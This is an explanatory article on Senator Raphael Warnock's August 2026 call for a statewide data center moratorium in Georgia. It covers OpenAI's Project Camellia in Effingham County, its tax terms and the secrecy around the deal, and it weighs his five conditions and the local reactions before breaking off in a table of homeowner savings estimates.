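# Reactions to Senator Warnock's August 2026 call for a data center moratorium in Georgia

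## The OpenAI project and Georgia's data center rules before 28 August 2026

Raphael Warnock, a Democratic U.S. senator from Georgia, called on 28 August 2026 for a statewide moratorium (a temporary halt on approvals or construction) on data centers, which house the computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence (AI). He made the call while visiting Effingham County, near Savannah, where OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, plans a $20 billion data center campus. He cited the lack of transparency there and in other counties, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*.

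The dispute over that campus was then five weeks old, but Georgians had been arguing over data centers for much longer. Metro Atlanta has become the country's second-largest data center market, behind northern Virginia, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia's data center future* (2026). Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a University of Georgia study for the state auditor, counted 63 active data centers in the state, 35 under construction and 249 more that developers had announced. Most are around Atlanta. The OpenAI campus in Effingham, a heavily Republican county of about 75,000 people, would be the first data center on the Georgia coast.

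### Project Camellia

OpenAI calls the campus Project Camellia. Four buildings with 4.4 million square feet of floor space would stand on 1,400 acres of the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, a 2,600-acre industrial park outside the town of Rincon. Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, is to supply 3.2 gigawatts (GW) in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's 22 July announcement, *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026).

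A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. The Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* cites an IBM figure of about 100 megawatts for a traditional large data center, so Camellia would draw as much power as 32 of them. The Current GA's *$20 billion OpenAI data center to open in Effingham County* (2026) reported that the supply would be enough for more than 2 million homes, and Warnock's office later said 2.3 million. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026) compared it to the output of almost three reactors at Plant Vogtle, Georgia's largest nuclear station.

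OpenAI has committed to spend $20 billion on the project to qualify for local incentives. The full cost could exceed $30 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center* (2026). w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) attributes Bloomberg's estimate to Sachin Katti, OpenAI's vice president for compute strategy.

OpenAI must provide at least 400 jobs at an average wage of $80,000, though the workers may be employed by contractors and the agreement does not require health insurance or pensions. A senior OpenAI official told the Atlanta paper that the company plans for 1,000 or more jobs. OpenAI intends to start construction in early 2027.

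The tax terms matter more to the county than the jobs do. The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority, the public agency that negotiated with OpenAI, granted the company a 50% local property tax abatement for 15 years. During that time, the campus will stay off the county's tax roll, and OpenAI will instead pay half the normal bill each year, calculated at 2026 tax rates even if rates later change.

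The arrangement is indirect because Georgia gives extra money to school systems with a small tax base per pupil, and Effingham's schools might have lost that grant if $20 billion of property had been added to the tax roll. Brandt Herndon, the development authority's chief executive, put OpenAI's payments at about $870 million over the 15 years. County leaders want to use the money to abolish the county's property tax on owner-occupied homes, a plan they call Project Zero. Both the payments and the plan depend on how appraisers value the buildings and machines as construction proceeds, and the company may hire its own appraiser with the county's approval.

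### How the county made the deal

OpenAI needed no rezoning because the land has been zoned industrial since 2006, when the development authority bought it. In 2016 the authority signed a 75-year agreement that made Broe Real Estate Group and its railroad and logistics subsidiary, OmniTRAX, master developer of the park, with wide freedom to market the land and sign contracts.

In January 2025, county commissioners approved a table of permitted uses that listed data centers in light industrial zones, and in April 2025 they extended it to heavy industrial zones, according to the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*. Listed uses may go ahead "by right", meaning without significant review. Tim Callanan, the county manager, told the paper in July 2026 that the county had adopted a fairly standard list and that nobody had asked for data centers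 in particular.

In August The Current GA, a news site on the Georgia coast, reconstructed the talks over the project from more than 150 pages of records and from unnamed people who knew about the talks. In October 2025 a Georgia Power representative presented hypothetical revenue figures for Effingham at the county commissioners' annual retreat. On 30 October the utility arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and the development authority. OpenAI then negotiated separately with the authority over taxes, with Broe over the land and with Georgia Power over electricity. County officials did not take part in the land or electricity talks, although a failure in either would have ended the project.

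OpenAI insisted on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) that required the signers to keep the talks secret. Herndon said in July that about three quarters of the companies he deals with ask for one. A company comparing sites has an ordinary commercial reason to ask, since publicity can raise land prices and weaken its bargaining position.

The NDAs explain only part of the silence. Several county commissioners and the school superintendent, Yancy Ford, knew about the talks but had not signed anything. Commissioner Roger Burdette later said they had kept quiet to avoid scaring OpenAI away. Residents also pointed out that an NDA about OpenAI did not prevent officials from discussing data centers in general, which were then a major dispute in neighboring communities. Callanan answered that the county's industrial zoning rules were tough enough to make such a discussion unnecessary.

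Officials' public statements made matters worse. At a town hall in Rincon on 21 April 2026, Herndon said that his agency was not actively considering a data center project, according to the Herald. He had by then been in talks with OpenAI for almost six months, and had been speaking to the company several times a week since the new year. That same month, leaders in Effingham and three nearby counties said that nobody had submitted a formal proposal, though early discussions were under way, according to the Statesboro Herald's *SE Georgia leaders discuss data centers as community concerns rise*. Their statement may have been literally true, since Burdette said that OpenAI put nothing in writing until very late, but it was hardly a candid description of the talks.

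In the spring, Effingham officials toured OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and came back reassured about noise. The Current GA first reported that OpenAI had paid for the trip. It later reported, citing an unnamed source, that the officials bought their own airfare and the development authority paid for the hotels. In August it was still waiting for the records. Representatives of OpenAI and Georgia Power met Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, in his office on 6 May.

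OpenAI released Herndon from his NDA on 13 July. Two days later, the company and Georgia Power sent state regulators a draft power contract of about 100 pages. On 21 July, the development authority's board unanimously approved a 26-page memorandum of understanding (a preliminary agreement) with an OpenAI affiliate, Octans GA LLC. The memorandum commits the company to invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five phases between 2028 and 2034, for totals of $20 billion and 400 jobs.

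Two people who knew of the planning told The Current GA that OpenAI had picked the date, which was two days before the board's usual meeting. The authority emailed seven people about the change three business days ahead and posted a notice on its building, but put nothing on its website. The agenda listed the item under a codename, "Project Gateway". Three OpenAI delegates attended, but no members of the general public did. Herndon said all the board's meetings comply with state law.

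### The open house of 23 July

OpenAI and the county announced the project on 22 July and held an open house at a Rincon school the next evening. Nearly 1,000 people came, most of them angry, according to The Current GA (2026), and about 300 protested outside. Some feared higher electricity bills, noise and environmental damage. Just as many objected to how officials had made the deal. "That's not how democracy is supposed to work," said Larry Holloway, a retired paper mill worker who had lived in the county for 50 years. A construction worker who gave only the name Scott said he would vote for Democrats for the first time in his life. Dozens of others came to ask about jobs.

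Aaron McLear, OpenAI's vice president for communications, told a reporter that evening that the project was "a done deal". Commissioners in the hall said that no issues remained that could hold it up, and told residents that the development authority made the decisions and commissioners had little influence. A petition against the project had more than 7,000 signatures by the end of the evening and more than 10,000 a day later.

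OpenAI, however, had written in its own announcement the day before that it was still at the beginning of the development process, with significant work left on design, phasing and financing. It promised to pay its own electricity costs, fund community projects and hold more public meetings. On 26 August, two days before Warnock's visit, the county's chamber of commerce and local officials held two question-and-answer sessions with Georgia Tech professors, which the Effingham Herald's *AI data centers* covered.

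### Who can stop a data center in Georgia

Warnock cannot impose a moratorium in Georgia himself. As a U.S. senator, he votes on federal law, but he cannot pass or veto state laws and has no say over Georgia Power's rates or a county's building permits. He can press those who hold such powers. On 23 July, the day of the open house, he had written to the federal Environmental Protection Agency to ask for guidance that would help communities protect their water as data centers multiply.

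Georgia's legislature, the General Assembly, has the broadest power because it can tell every county and city to stop issuing permits. Sponsors of moratorium bills in 2026 relied on a clause of the state constitution that they read as letting the legislature restrict land use to protect natural resources, the environment and "vital areas". The governor can sign or veto such a bill. Governors elsewhere had also acted on their own authority. In July, Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order aimed at a one-year moratorium on large new data centers, and in August Greg Abbott of Texas halted approvals until state agencies could audit the projects. Governor Kemp instead argued that each city or county should decide.

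The Public Service Commission (PSC), a state body of five elected members, regulates Georgia Power's rates and can influence data centers through their electricity supply. In December 2025 the PSC approved an expansion of almost 10 GW in Georgia Power's generating capacity, about 80% of it for data centers. Rejecting the expansion would have made it much harder to supply power to a campus like Camellia. The commissioners have less control over OpenAI's contract, which they may review but not veto, as The Current GA reported in August.

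Counties and cities decide most data center cases through zoning and permits. By the spring of 2026, more than a dozen Georgia counties, including Clayton and DeKalb, had adopted local moratoria, as had cities such as Roswell and LaGrange, according to Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics*. Port Wentworth, in the county next to Effingham, had one too. Effingham's commissioners had given up their main means of control when they listed data centers as a permitted use, but OpenAI must still submit a site plan showing the layout of buildings and infrastructure, which the commissioners must approve before construction can begin. Callanan said in July that he did not expect many hurdles.

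Before the county can take up the site plan, the project must go through a state process for Developments of Regional Impact, which are projects so large that their effects are likely to cross local borders. The county files forms that describe the project's needs. A regional body, in this case the Coastal Regional Commission, then evaluates them and gives neighboring governments a chance to weigh the effects. The commission can delay a project by asking for more information, but the host government makes the final decision, so the review is much weaker than a state permit.

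Effingham left water use, energy supply and environmental effects blank on its first form, filed on 22 July. Callanan told The Current GA that the county could fill them in only after the state's feedback. But officials in Troup and Clayton counties included estimates of water demand and traffic in the forms they filed that week for other data centers. Effingham filed the second part on 29 July, and a state filing now projects water use of 30,000 gallons a day, about as much as 100 homes use. Sources differ on whether the review lasts at most 30 days or roughly 45. If it lasts roughly 45, it was still open when Warnock arrived.

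### The sales-tax exemption

Since 2018, Georgia has also encouraged large data centers by exempting them from sales tax on servers, related equipment and some building materials. In a county of more than 50,000 people, such as Effingham, a developer must invest at least $250 million and create 25 jobs to qualify. A separate exemption covers bulk purchases of computer equipment. The governor's office says the data center exemption is due to expire at the end of 2031, but the University of Georgia researchers give 2033.

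The two exemptions have cost far more than the state forecast. In May 2025, budget officials expected them to cost about $327 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. Eight months later, they raised that estimate to $2.5 billion, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026) reported in February, and projected nearly $3 billion for 2027. Justice and Shepherd put the cost at $474 million for fiscal 2025. They counted only the data center exemption and only the state's share of the tax, whereas the $2.5 billion covers both exemptions and includes lost local revenue.

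Critics often say that Georgia gets back 24 cents for every dollar of tax it gives up. Speakers used this figure in a 2024 legislative debate, according to the Sierra Club's *Response to Gov. Kemp's veto of HB 1192*. It matches the arithmetic in the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2022), which summarizes an earlier University of Georgia study. Too few companies had used the sales tax exemption for the researchers to publish real data, so they modeled one $800 million data center. The state would forgo about $80 million in sales tax on it and collect about $19.4 million in other taxes during construction, or 24 cents on the dollar.

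That result was, if anything, too favorable to the exemption, because the researchers assumed that 90% of data centers would not have come to Georgia without it. Using records from 34 data centers, Justice and Shepherd estimated in 2025 that only 30% of the construction was due to the tax break. By their figures, the state recovered $41.5 million of the $474 million it gave up in fiscal 2025, or about nine cents on the dollar.

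Defenders of the exemption can cite the same studies, because tax revenue is not the only measure of return. Justice and Shepherd projected that each forgone dollar would add about $2.86 to the state's economy between 2018 and 2030, against $1.32 if the state collected the dollar and spent it on public services. The auditor's office confused this side of the argument in December 2025, when it credited the exemption with 28,350 construction jobs. It cut the number to 8,505 in January without explanation, according to GPB's *Error in state auditors' data center review inflated job production* (2026). The corrected figure is exactly 30% of the original, so the first version had evidently counted every data center construction job, including those that would have existed without the tax break.

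### The 2024 veto and the failed bills of 2026

In 2024, lawmakers tried to pause the exemption with House Bill 1192, which would have stopped the state from issuing new exemption certificates for two years. The Senate passed it 29 to 22 on 14 March (LegiScan, *GA HB1192*, 2024). After heavy lobbying to keep the tax break, Kemp vetoed the bill. He objected to its timing, writing in *2024 Session of the Georgia General Assembly Veto Messages* (2024) that the legislature had extended the exemption only two years earlier, that companies had invested in reliance on that extension, and that the bill's abrupt 1 July deadline would have cut off projects already in development.

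Georgia legislators took up data centers again in 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) listed four bills that would have ended or suspended the exemption, some within months. Other bills would have protected households from the cost of power plants built for data centers, and House Speaker Jon Burns, a Republican from Effingham County, backed one of them. About 20 data center measures failed in that session.

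Two of them were moratorium bills by Democratic state representatives. Ruwa Romman's *House Bill 1012* (Georgia General Assembly, 2026) had bipartisan sponsors and would have barred every county, city and local authority from issuing permits for new data centers until 1 March 2027. Derrick Jackson's *House Bill 1059* (Georgia General Assembly, 2026) would have done the same from 1 July 2026 to the end of 2028 and set up a 14-member commission to study the industry's effects. The commission's report would have been due in October 2029, nine months after the ban ended. Romman's bill got no further than a second reading in the House on 28 January, according to the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026), and Jackson's stalled at the same stage on 2 February. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic nominee for governor, took up the idea of a temporary statewide halt that spring.

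Both bills exempted only projects that had their permits before 1 July 2026. Either would have applied to Project Camellia, because in late July OpenAI had not yet submitted a formal site plan to the county. Romman's bill would have delayed the company by a few weeks at most, since it did not plan to start building until early 2027. Jackson's would have kept the site empty through 2028, when Georgia Power is to begin delivering electricity.

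## What Warnock asked for on 28 August 2026

That Friday morning in Effingham County, Warnock viewed the OpenAI site with John Smith, who lives across the street from it, and then met a handful of residents at a Lutheran church in Guyton, about 11 miles away. The closed-door meeting lasted about 30 minutes, The Current GA reported. Some of the residents belonged to the Protect Effingham Alliance, a local nonprofit that Smith helps lead. According to Warnock's office, they told him they feared higher utility costs and more water, light and noise pollution.

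He then spoke to reporters outside. A photograph accompanying the Effingham Herald's *Warnock Criticizes Lack of Transparency on Effingham Data Center* shows Smith and four other residents standing behind him. Smith thanked Warnock, a Democrat, for coming to a county that often votes Republican, as Jones reported in *Warnock calls for Georgia data center moratorium* (2026). Georgia Power and OpenAI had finalized their electricity contract the day before, according to WSB-TV's *After giant Georgia data center approval, Warnock pushes for state moratorium* (2026).

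Warnock called for a halt to data center construction throughout Georgia. The state could lift it for a specific project only on these conditions:

- The data center causes no increase in water or electric bills.
- Developers get no "sweetheart tax giveaways".
- There are no NDAs.
- The data center causes no air or water pollution.
- There is no ambiguity about noise and light pollution.

Warnock does not oppose data centers in principle. He told reporters that companies that come to build and create jobs must also build relationships with the people who already live there.

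### The case he made

The secrecy of the deal seemed to exasperate Warnock most. He said that it was "worked out in the dark, under the cover of night", and asked how anyone could bring a multibillion-dollar site to a community without a single hearing there, as Swartz reported in *Warnock blasts OpenAI, Effingham for doing data center deal 'in the dark'* (2026). The project's history largely supports his criticism, since the July open house and the August question sessions both came after the development authority had approved its agreement with OpenAI. He was too generous to the county when he described the few officials who knew of the talks as bound by NDAs, because some of them had not signed any.

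Eric Johnson, a member of the development authority, had already defended the secrecy, reportedly saying "You can't have a public negotiation" and that residents would have refused a data center on the basis of misinformation and social media posts. Bargaining over land and taxes does require some confidentiality, but Johnson was also arguing that officials should hide a project because the public would reject it. Warnock replied to that argument. He called it "the height of arrogance and hubris" to go ahead without hearing from residents, and said, "This is not OpenAI County. This is Effingham County."

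Warnock relied on an argument about competition to justify a statewide halt, since bad conduct in one county would not be enough by itself. He called Congress "feckless" and too slow to regulate AI and data centers, and said that without federal guardrails "local communities and states find themselves in a race to the bottom".

The reasoning is roughly that a developer can often choose among several counties. If one insists on full taxes, strict noise limits or an open process, the developer may go to a neighboring one, so each county has a reason to ask for less than its residents want. Minimum terms that apply everywhere remove that reason. Commissioner Burdette gave a fair example of the fear Warnock had in mind, explaining that Effingham's leaders had stayed silent to avoid scaring OpenAI away.

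A Georgia moratorium would stop the state's counties from undercutting one another, but developers could still go to Alabama or South Carolina.

Warnock's own evidence on local bargaining is also mixed. In his 23 July letter to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) (Sen. Raphael Warnock's office, 2026), he described a Georgia data center that asked for 9 million gallons of water a day before local negotiators reduced the figure to 300,000. In Fayetteville, by contrast, a data center used nearly 30 million gallons without paying for them, partly because it had installed a connection that the water utility did not know about. Evidently, only some local governments can protect their interests when dealing with data centers. That is a good argument for statewide minimum standards, but a weaker one for stopping construction until every project meets them.

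### What he had done before

None of Warnock's earlier steps on data centers would have stopped one from being built. On 13 November 2025, he and five other senators signed a letter by Ed Markey of Massachusetts to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission (Sen. Ed Markey's office, 2025). They asked FERC to reject plans that would spread the cost of power lines for data centers across a whole region, and to investigate how much households were already paying. The letter's main evidence came from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, where the cost of securing enough power for peak demand had risen from $2.2 billion to $16.6 billion in a year. Georgia is outside PJM, and the PSC sets Georgia Power's rates, so FERC could have granted every request without doing much for Georgia households.

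Warnock also secured $50 million for water and energy projects in the annual funding legislation for 2026. The money was meant to help communities where new development, including factories and data centers, strains supplies. His tone was much warmer then. In his office's *Warnock Secures $50M to Address Growing Energy and Water Demands*, he said new projects were bringing "jobs and exciting opportunities" to Georgia but also putting pressure on local resources.

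Warnock was sharper in his letter to the EPA, accusing the agency of standing on the sidelines while small communities negotiated against corporations whose lawyers "may negotiate dozens of deals at a time". He also used the phrase "race to the bottom" for the first time. He noted that 24 Georgia cities and counties had adopted moratoria but did not ask for one himself, and he wrote that rural communities "quite reasonably" wanted economic development. He asked the EPA to publish best practices on water and to brief his office in person within four weeks of receiving the letter.

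The four weeks from the letter's date ended on 20 August. On the day of the visit, Warnock's office confirmed to The Current GA that federal officials had not responded to his appeals. "Simply put, I'm alarmed," Warnock said, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Warnock, Kemp clash over Georgia data center boom* (2026). In five weeks he had gone from requesting advice from federal agencies, which a senator helps to fund and oversee, to demanding a halt, which is a matter of state law.

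### The five conditions

His office published each condition as a single line without definitions, and some are much harder to meet than they look.

**Water and electric bills.** Showing that a data center has not raised anyone's bill requires comparing actual bills with what customers would have paid without it. The PSC is the natural body to judge this for electricity. Its chairman, Jason Shaw, and Commissioner Tricia Pridemore had already defended its record in an April 2026 letter to FERC describing the steps it had taken to protect existing customers, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *Chairman Shaw, Commissioner Pridemore Address Data Center Issues in Letter to FERC* (2026). Georgia Power maintains that revenue from large users will lower everyone's bills.

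Critics think households are already paying. A July opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) argued that residential and small business customers had been covering some of the data centers' fuel costs since 1 June. It also cited a Georgia Power executive who told state senators in February that the utility was not collecting large down payments for new gas plants because all customers can use the system. If the piece is right about fuel, Warnock's condition, read literally, would block any new data center that Georgia Power supplied on the same terms, since even a one-cent increase would count.

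State lawmakers had considered a similar rule that year. Senate Bill 34, sponsored by the Republican Chuck Hufstetler, would have barred utilities from passing the fuel, generation and transmission costs of data centers on to residents, according to States Newsroom's *Outrage over surge of data centers in Georgia* (January 2026). Georgia Power opposed the ban. Aaron Mitchell, a senior vice president, said the company agreed with its intent but found the drafting "inartful", according to Capitol Beat's *GA Sen committee votes down bill to protect GA Power ratepayers*. Athens CEO's *Georgia Senate GOP Targets Data Centers* (March 2026) reported that lawmakers then removed the ban and kept only a requirement that utility contracts protect smaller customers. Warnock's condition is stricter than even the original version of SB 34, which covered only particular costs and did not guarantee the size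 of anyone's electricity bill.

Outsiders would struggle to check the result. Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) reported in January that technology companies would not disclose the rates their data centers pay for power when a group of U.S. senators asked. The senators also warned that residents could be left with the costs if a company abandoned its data center. A regulator who certified a project before construction would therefore be relying on a forecast. Water bills would need a separate judgment, probably by the local utility.

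**Tax giveaways.** The scope of this request depends on the word "sweetheart", which suggests an unusually generous deal for a favored company. Effingham's privately negotiated abatement for OpenAI could fit that description. The state sales-tax exemption is harder to classify, since any company that invests enough can claim it. Warnock probably had both in mind. In July, his office's *Warnock Calls for Community Protections from Data Centers* criticized Georgia's "lucrative state tax incentives" and mentioned Kemp's 2024 veto. Compliance would be easy to check because tax breaks are documented, but somebody other than the development authority would have to decide which ones were too generous.

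**NDAs.** The ban on NDAs is the clearest condition, but it is broader than it needs to be. Taken literally, it would forbid a developer to sign a confidentiality agreement with a landowner, an equipment supplier or its own staff. The Current GA described it as applying to the parties to the deal. Officials and companies could certify in writing that they had signed no NDAs. It is less clear whether a project would comply if its NDAs had already ended, as Herndon's had in July. If it would, developers could keep a project secret until the day they announced it.

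**Air and water pollution.** No large construction project could meet this condition to the letter. Earthworks send some sediment into streams, and most data centers' backup diesel generators emit exhaust whenever operators test them. It is also unclear whether to count emissions from the gas plants that supply the electricity. State and federal regulators could certify that a project complies with its permits, but permits limit pollution rather than prohibit it. Warnock may have meant only that developers must stay within the legal limits. If so, the condition would add little to existing law beyond making developers prove compliance in advance.

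**Noise and light.** The "no ambiguity" wording is surprisingly weak here, because a developer could satisfy it by publishing exact noise levels, however loud. The Current GA and Swartz both reported that Warnock wanted to *prevent* noise and light pollution, which is far stricter and may be closer to what he told them. His office kept the "no ambiguity" wording when it repeated the conditions a week later. Even the weaker version would have improved on what Effingham residents had heard. The Current GA (2026) reported that in July Burdette assured two voters that the data center he had toured was "quieter than a machine shop". A county could instead set a decibel limit at the property line and write it into the site plan.

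On 28 August, Project Camellia did not meet all five conditions. OpenAI had pledged to pay its own electricity costs and limit its water use, but had accepted a large tax abatement and negotiated under NDAs.

The conditions have two odd omissions, given what Warnock had said. His main complaint was that nobody had held a hearing, yet none of the conditions requires a hearing or a vote. His EPA letter was mostly about how much water data centers use during a historic drought, but the conditions cover only water bills and water pollution, so a data center could draw heavily on a river and still meet them.

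### What the proposal leaves open

Warnock gave no end date for the moratorium. Most moratoria expire, because their purpose is to give officials time to write rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, describes local moratoria as time-bound and recommends at least 180 days. Romman's failed bill and the New York governor's order both set time limits. Warnock's moratorium would apply indefinitely to any project that failed a condition, so it would work more like a permanent licensing rule than a pause.

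Warnock also did not set a minimum size. His office's follow-up release, *ICYMI*, called for a halt to "all" data center construction, which would cover a small server building as well as a 3.2 GW campus. In April, leaders in Statesboro, about an hour from Savannah, were fielding queries about smaller data centers and considering vacant properties that might house them, the Statesboro Herald reported. The City of Savannah drafted its own, narrower moratorium, which covers data centers of 10 megawatts or more and includes criteria for exceptions, an automatic end and a clause on vested rights, meaning rights developers have already acquired. In a general commentary on moratorium bills, the Washington think tank Brookings warned that broad drafting could cause serious financial problems for many companies, and recommended audits, reporting rules and community benefit agreements instead.

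Reporters differed on how the moratorium would treat projects already under way. WSB-TV reported that it would start with the Effingham campus. Swartz wrote of a halt to "similar projects" going forward, which could be read as exempting Effingham. A ban on "construction" might also cover sites where builders are already at work. Lawmakers would have to state explicitly whether projects under way are covered, as Romman and Jackson did in their bills.

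The largest gap is in enforcement, because Warnock's office did not name a body to impose the halt or to decide when a project had met the conditions to proceed. No existing Georgia agency could easily judge all five conditions, since they involve electricity rates, water bills, local taxes, confidentiality, pollution permits and county noise rules. The legislature could create such a body or divide the work among existing ones. If it left the decision to the host county, Effingham's commissioners would judge a project they had already welcomed.

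## How Effingham residents and county leaders answered

The residents who met Warnock on 28 August were glad he had come. Smith said that worry about the project crossed political lines and that people expect their representatives to look after them "even if we didn't necessarily vote for them", Jones reported. Isaiah Scott, who founded a conservation group in Rincon, had never seen Effingham so united, though he thought it unfortunate that a data center was the reason. Carrie Weber, who lives in a rural part of the county, told WSB-TV that people were scared because officials had given them too little information.

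The people who stood behind Warnock at the press conference were not a fair sample of the county, and Scott had opposed the project since July, but other evidence supports Smith's point about party. The Current GA (2026) reports that Larry Holloway and his friend Scott Gordy, both self-described Republicans, argued for 15 minutes at the July open house with Commissioner Burdette, also a Republican. Burdette told them the project was a first step toward ending their property taxes. Gordy answered that Rick Jackson, the Republican candidate for governor, had already promised to end them. The Effingham Herald's *Hundreds Pack OpenAI Data Center Meeting in Effingham* reports that Chris Barber, who works in AI and sees its benefits, wore a shirt opposing data centers to the same event because he disliked the project's location and secrecy.

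These July statements came before Warnock's call for a statewide moratorium, and opposing Project Camellia does not necessarily mean supporting one. Gordy also suspected that angry Republicans would skip Burdette's race on the ballot rather than vote for a Democrat.

Few residents have spoken publicly for the project. Nicholas Dowling, a Rincon consultant and AI strategist, told the Herald in July that he was "very excited" and expected it to bring work for electricians, caterers and security firms. He had already sent OpenAI his résumé. Jones, WSB-TV and The Current GA quoted no residents who objected to Warnock's visit. Supporters may have been quieter, since people content with a project have less reason to give up an evening for it.

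### The Protect Effingham Alliance

The alliance, which Smith chairs, began organizing about a week after OpenAI's announcement and became a nonprofit on 17 August. It had more than 100 members by then or soon after, many of whom had never attended a local government meeting, according to the Effingham Herald's *Protect Effingham Alliance Forms Amid OpenAI Data Center Concerns*. It describes itself as nonpartisan. Its stated aims before Warnock's visit were fairly modest. Evan Karp, its media liaison, wanted to "slow everything down", make OpenAI's promises legally enforceable and have independent experts study the project. Members also saw Camellia as the latest case of overdevelopment in a county whose population had doubled since 2000.

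At a county commission work session on 29 August, the day after the visit, Smith went further and demanded an 18-month moratorium in Effingham. He repeated Warnock's line that this was not OpenAI County, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center*. He conceded that his moratorium would not affect Camellia, the project that had brought everyone to the meeting. It was therefore much weaker than Warnock's on that project, but the commissioners had the power to enact it.

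The county had scheduled the session before Warnock came, so it was not a reply to him. The Current GA (2026) reported that close to 100 people attended in two rooms, almost all of them opposed to the project. Callanan, the county manager, first gave a presentation of at least 80 minutes, and the audience applauded when a resident, Al Levey, told him he was wasting their time.

Weber said that rural customers already go 8 to 14 days without power after a hurricane, and feared that the utility would reconnect the data center first. Nancy Walmsley asked whether rising demand for natural gas would push up household bills. Kenny Lak, a Rincon attorney, objected to putting large batteries over ground that feeds an aquifer, and told commissioners they could still refuse the site plan. By 3 September, three other residents had sued over the county's zoning rule, The Current GA (2026) reported.

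### The official replies

The development authority and the Effingham chamber of commerce thanked Warnock for his concern and agreed that people should ask hard questions, but told WSB-TV that "we cannot afford to lose sight of the opportunity in front of us". The remarks the station quoted do not mention the moratorium or any of the five conditions. County leaders did not respond to WSB-TV's questions about the project and the complaints of secrecy.

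The reply closely resembles a column that Susan Kraut, the chamber's chief executive, wrote in early August. In *Chamber CEO*, she supported the project "not as a blank check" and asked officials to explain what they had approved and how they would measure OpenAI's commitments. She admitted that some specialized work would go to firms outside the county.

Two commissioners went further on 29 August. Burdette, who had told voters in July to trust the county's leaders, said "I was wrong" and that he should have made the project public. Beth Helmly wanted everything in writing. Both said the commission might consider a moratorium on future data centers and favored making them a conditional use, which requires additional review. Neither the Herald nor The Current GA linked this change of tone to Warnock, and Burdette's contested election in November gave him his own reason for it. He was still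 asking for clearer assurances on noise and safety that month, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026).

On 31 August, three days after Warnock complained about missing hearings, the Effingham Industrial Authority's board met to vote on how to use money from the project. Several residents tried to speak but learned that the board did not allow public comment at a special meeting, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026). "We're constantly being pushed out," said Raymond Carver, who lives near the site and had met Warnock.

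### Whether the secrecy was justified

According to The Current GA, Eric Johnson had defended negotiating in private partly because he expected misinformation and "what Virginia looks like" to turn residents against a data center. Warnock called that attitude arrogant and accused officials of claiming to know best.

Johnson's commercial argument is reasonable. AJC (2026) explained that NDAs can protect a company's share price and avoid unsettling its operations elsewhere, as well as keep land prices from jumping. An agency that refuses to sign may lose the project to one that will. NDAs are also normal in this industry. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a research partner found them in at least 25 of 31 cases in Virginia, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

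But most of these benefits go to the company. The worry about land prices hardly applied in Effingham, because the authority, a public agency, owned the land and would have received more money from a higher price. The NDAs also protected OpenAI's bargaining power by stopping competing communities from discussing their offers openly, which is close to the race to the bottom that Warnock described.

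Secrecy gave the county a better chance of keeping OpenAI. Burdette said in July that the company had told officials it was looking at other places, and nobody can know whether publicity would have driven it away. But OpenAI had strong reasons to choose Effingham, including a large site with industrial zoning and high-voltage lines nearby. Mark Morgan, an Oregon city official whom Grieve interviewed for *Trump Says AI Data Centers Make Towns ‘Rich’*, said such sites have become scarce enough to give local governments more leverage than they had a few years ago. Pennsylvania may test whether publicity drives companies away, since Governor Josh Shapiro banned NDAs on data center projects in August for the agencies he oversees.

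Johnson was probably right that the public would have said no, since polls in Georgia and elsewhere show that most people do not want a data center near them. His claim that misinformation was to blame is less convincing. After hearing residents on 29 August, Burdette promised to look further into battery fires and natural gas costs, and Helmly said the meeting had made several issues more prominent for her. Commissioners could have raised those matters with OpenAI before July. Brett Sandusky, a mechanical engineer in the audience, offered to help them for free.

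The public mainly lost the chance to influence the tax terms before the authority signed them. Since the land needed no rezoning, the authority's meeting on 21 July was the only public vote on the deal before the announcement, and officials made it very easy to miss. The weekly Effingham Herald, which runs the county's legal notices, had published on 15 July and would not publish again until the day after the vote. County officials told the paper about the deal the day before the meeting but demanded that it hold the story until afterward, according to The Current GA (2026). Herndon's NDA had ended a week earlier and only last-minute details remained, so a need for confidential bargaining can't explain the embargo.

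### What the project would bring the county

The 400 jobs OpenAI must provide are few for a $20 billion investment, at $50 million per job. Officials make a better argument when they compare the campus with what else might have been built there, since land zoned for industry beside a fast-growing port was unlikely to stay empty. Callanan estimated in July that the alternative was about 8 million square feet of warehouses, and Burdette said he would rather have 400 jobs than 1,000 more trucks.

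Callanan told the 29 August session that OpenAI would pay the county $2.5 million and the schools $3.5 million in 2027, rising to $27 million and $39 million by 2032 (Jarrett, 2026, *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes*). If payments rose evenly until 2032 and then held steady, they would total roughly $810 million over 15 years, not far from Herndon's $870 million. However, servers lose value quickly, so the later payments depend on OpenAI continually replacing them.

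The authority had to repair the tax agreement within six weeks of approving it. The July version tied OpenAI's payments to the 2026 tax rate. The county and schools then planned to cut that same rate with money from the project, which would have reduced OpenAI's bill for 15 years. On 31 August the board substituted a fixed rate of 32 mills. (A mill is $1 of tax per $1,000 of assessed value.)

Estimates of the savings for homeowners vary widely:

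| Source | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| County announcement, 22 July | 40% of the average homeowner's property tax |
| The Current GA, 28 August | $720 a year on a $300,000 home |
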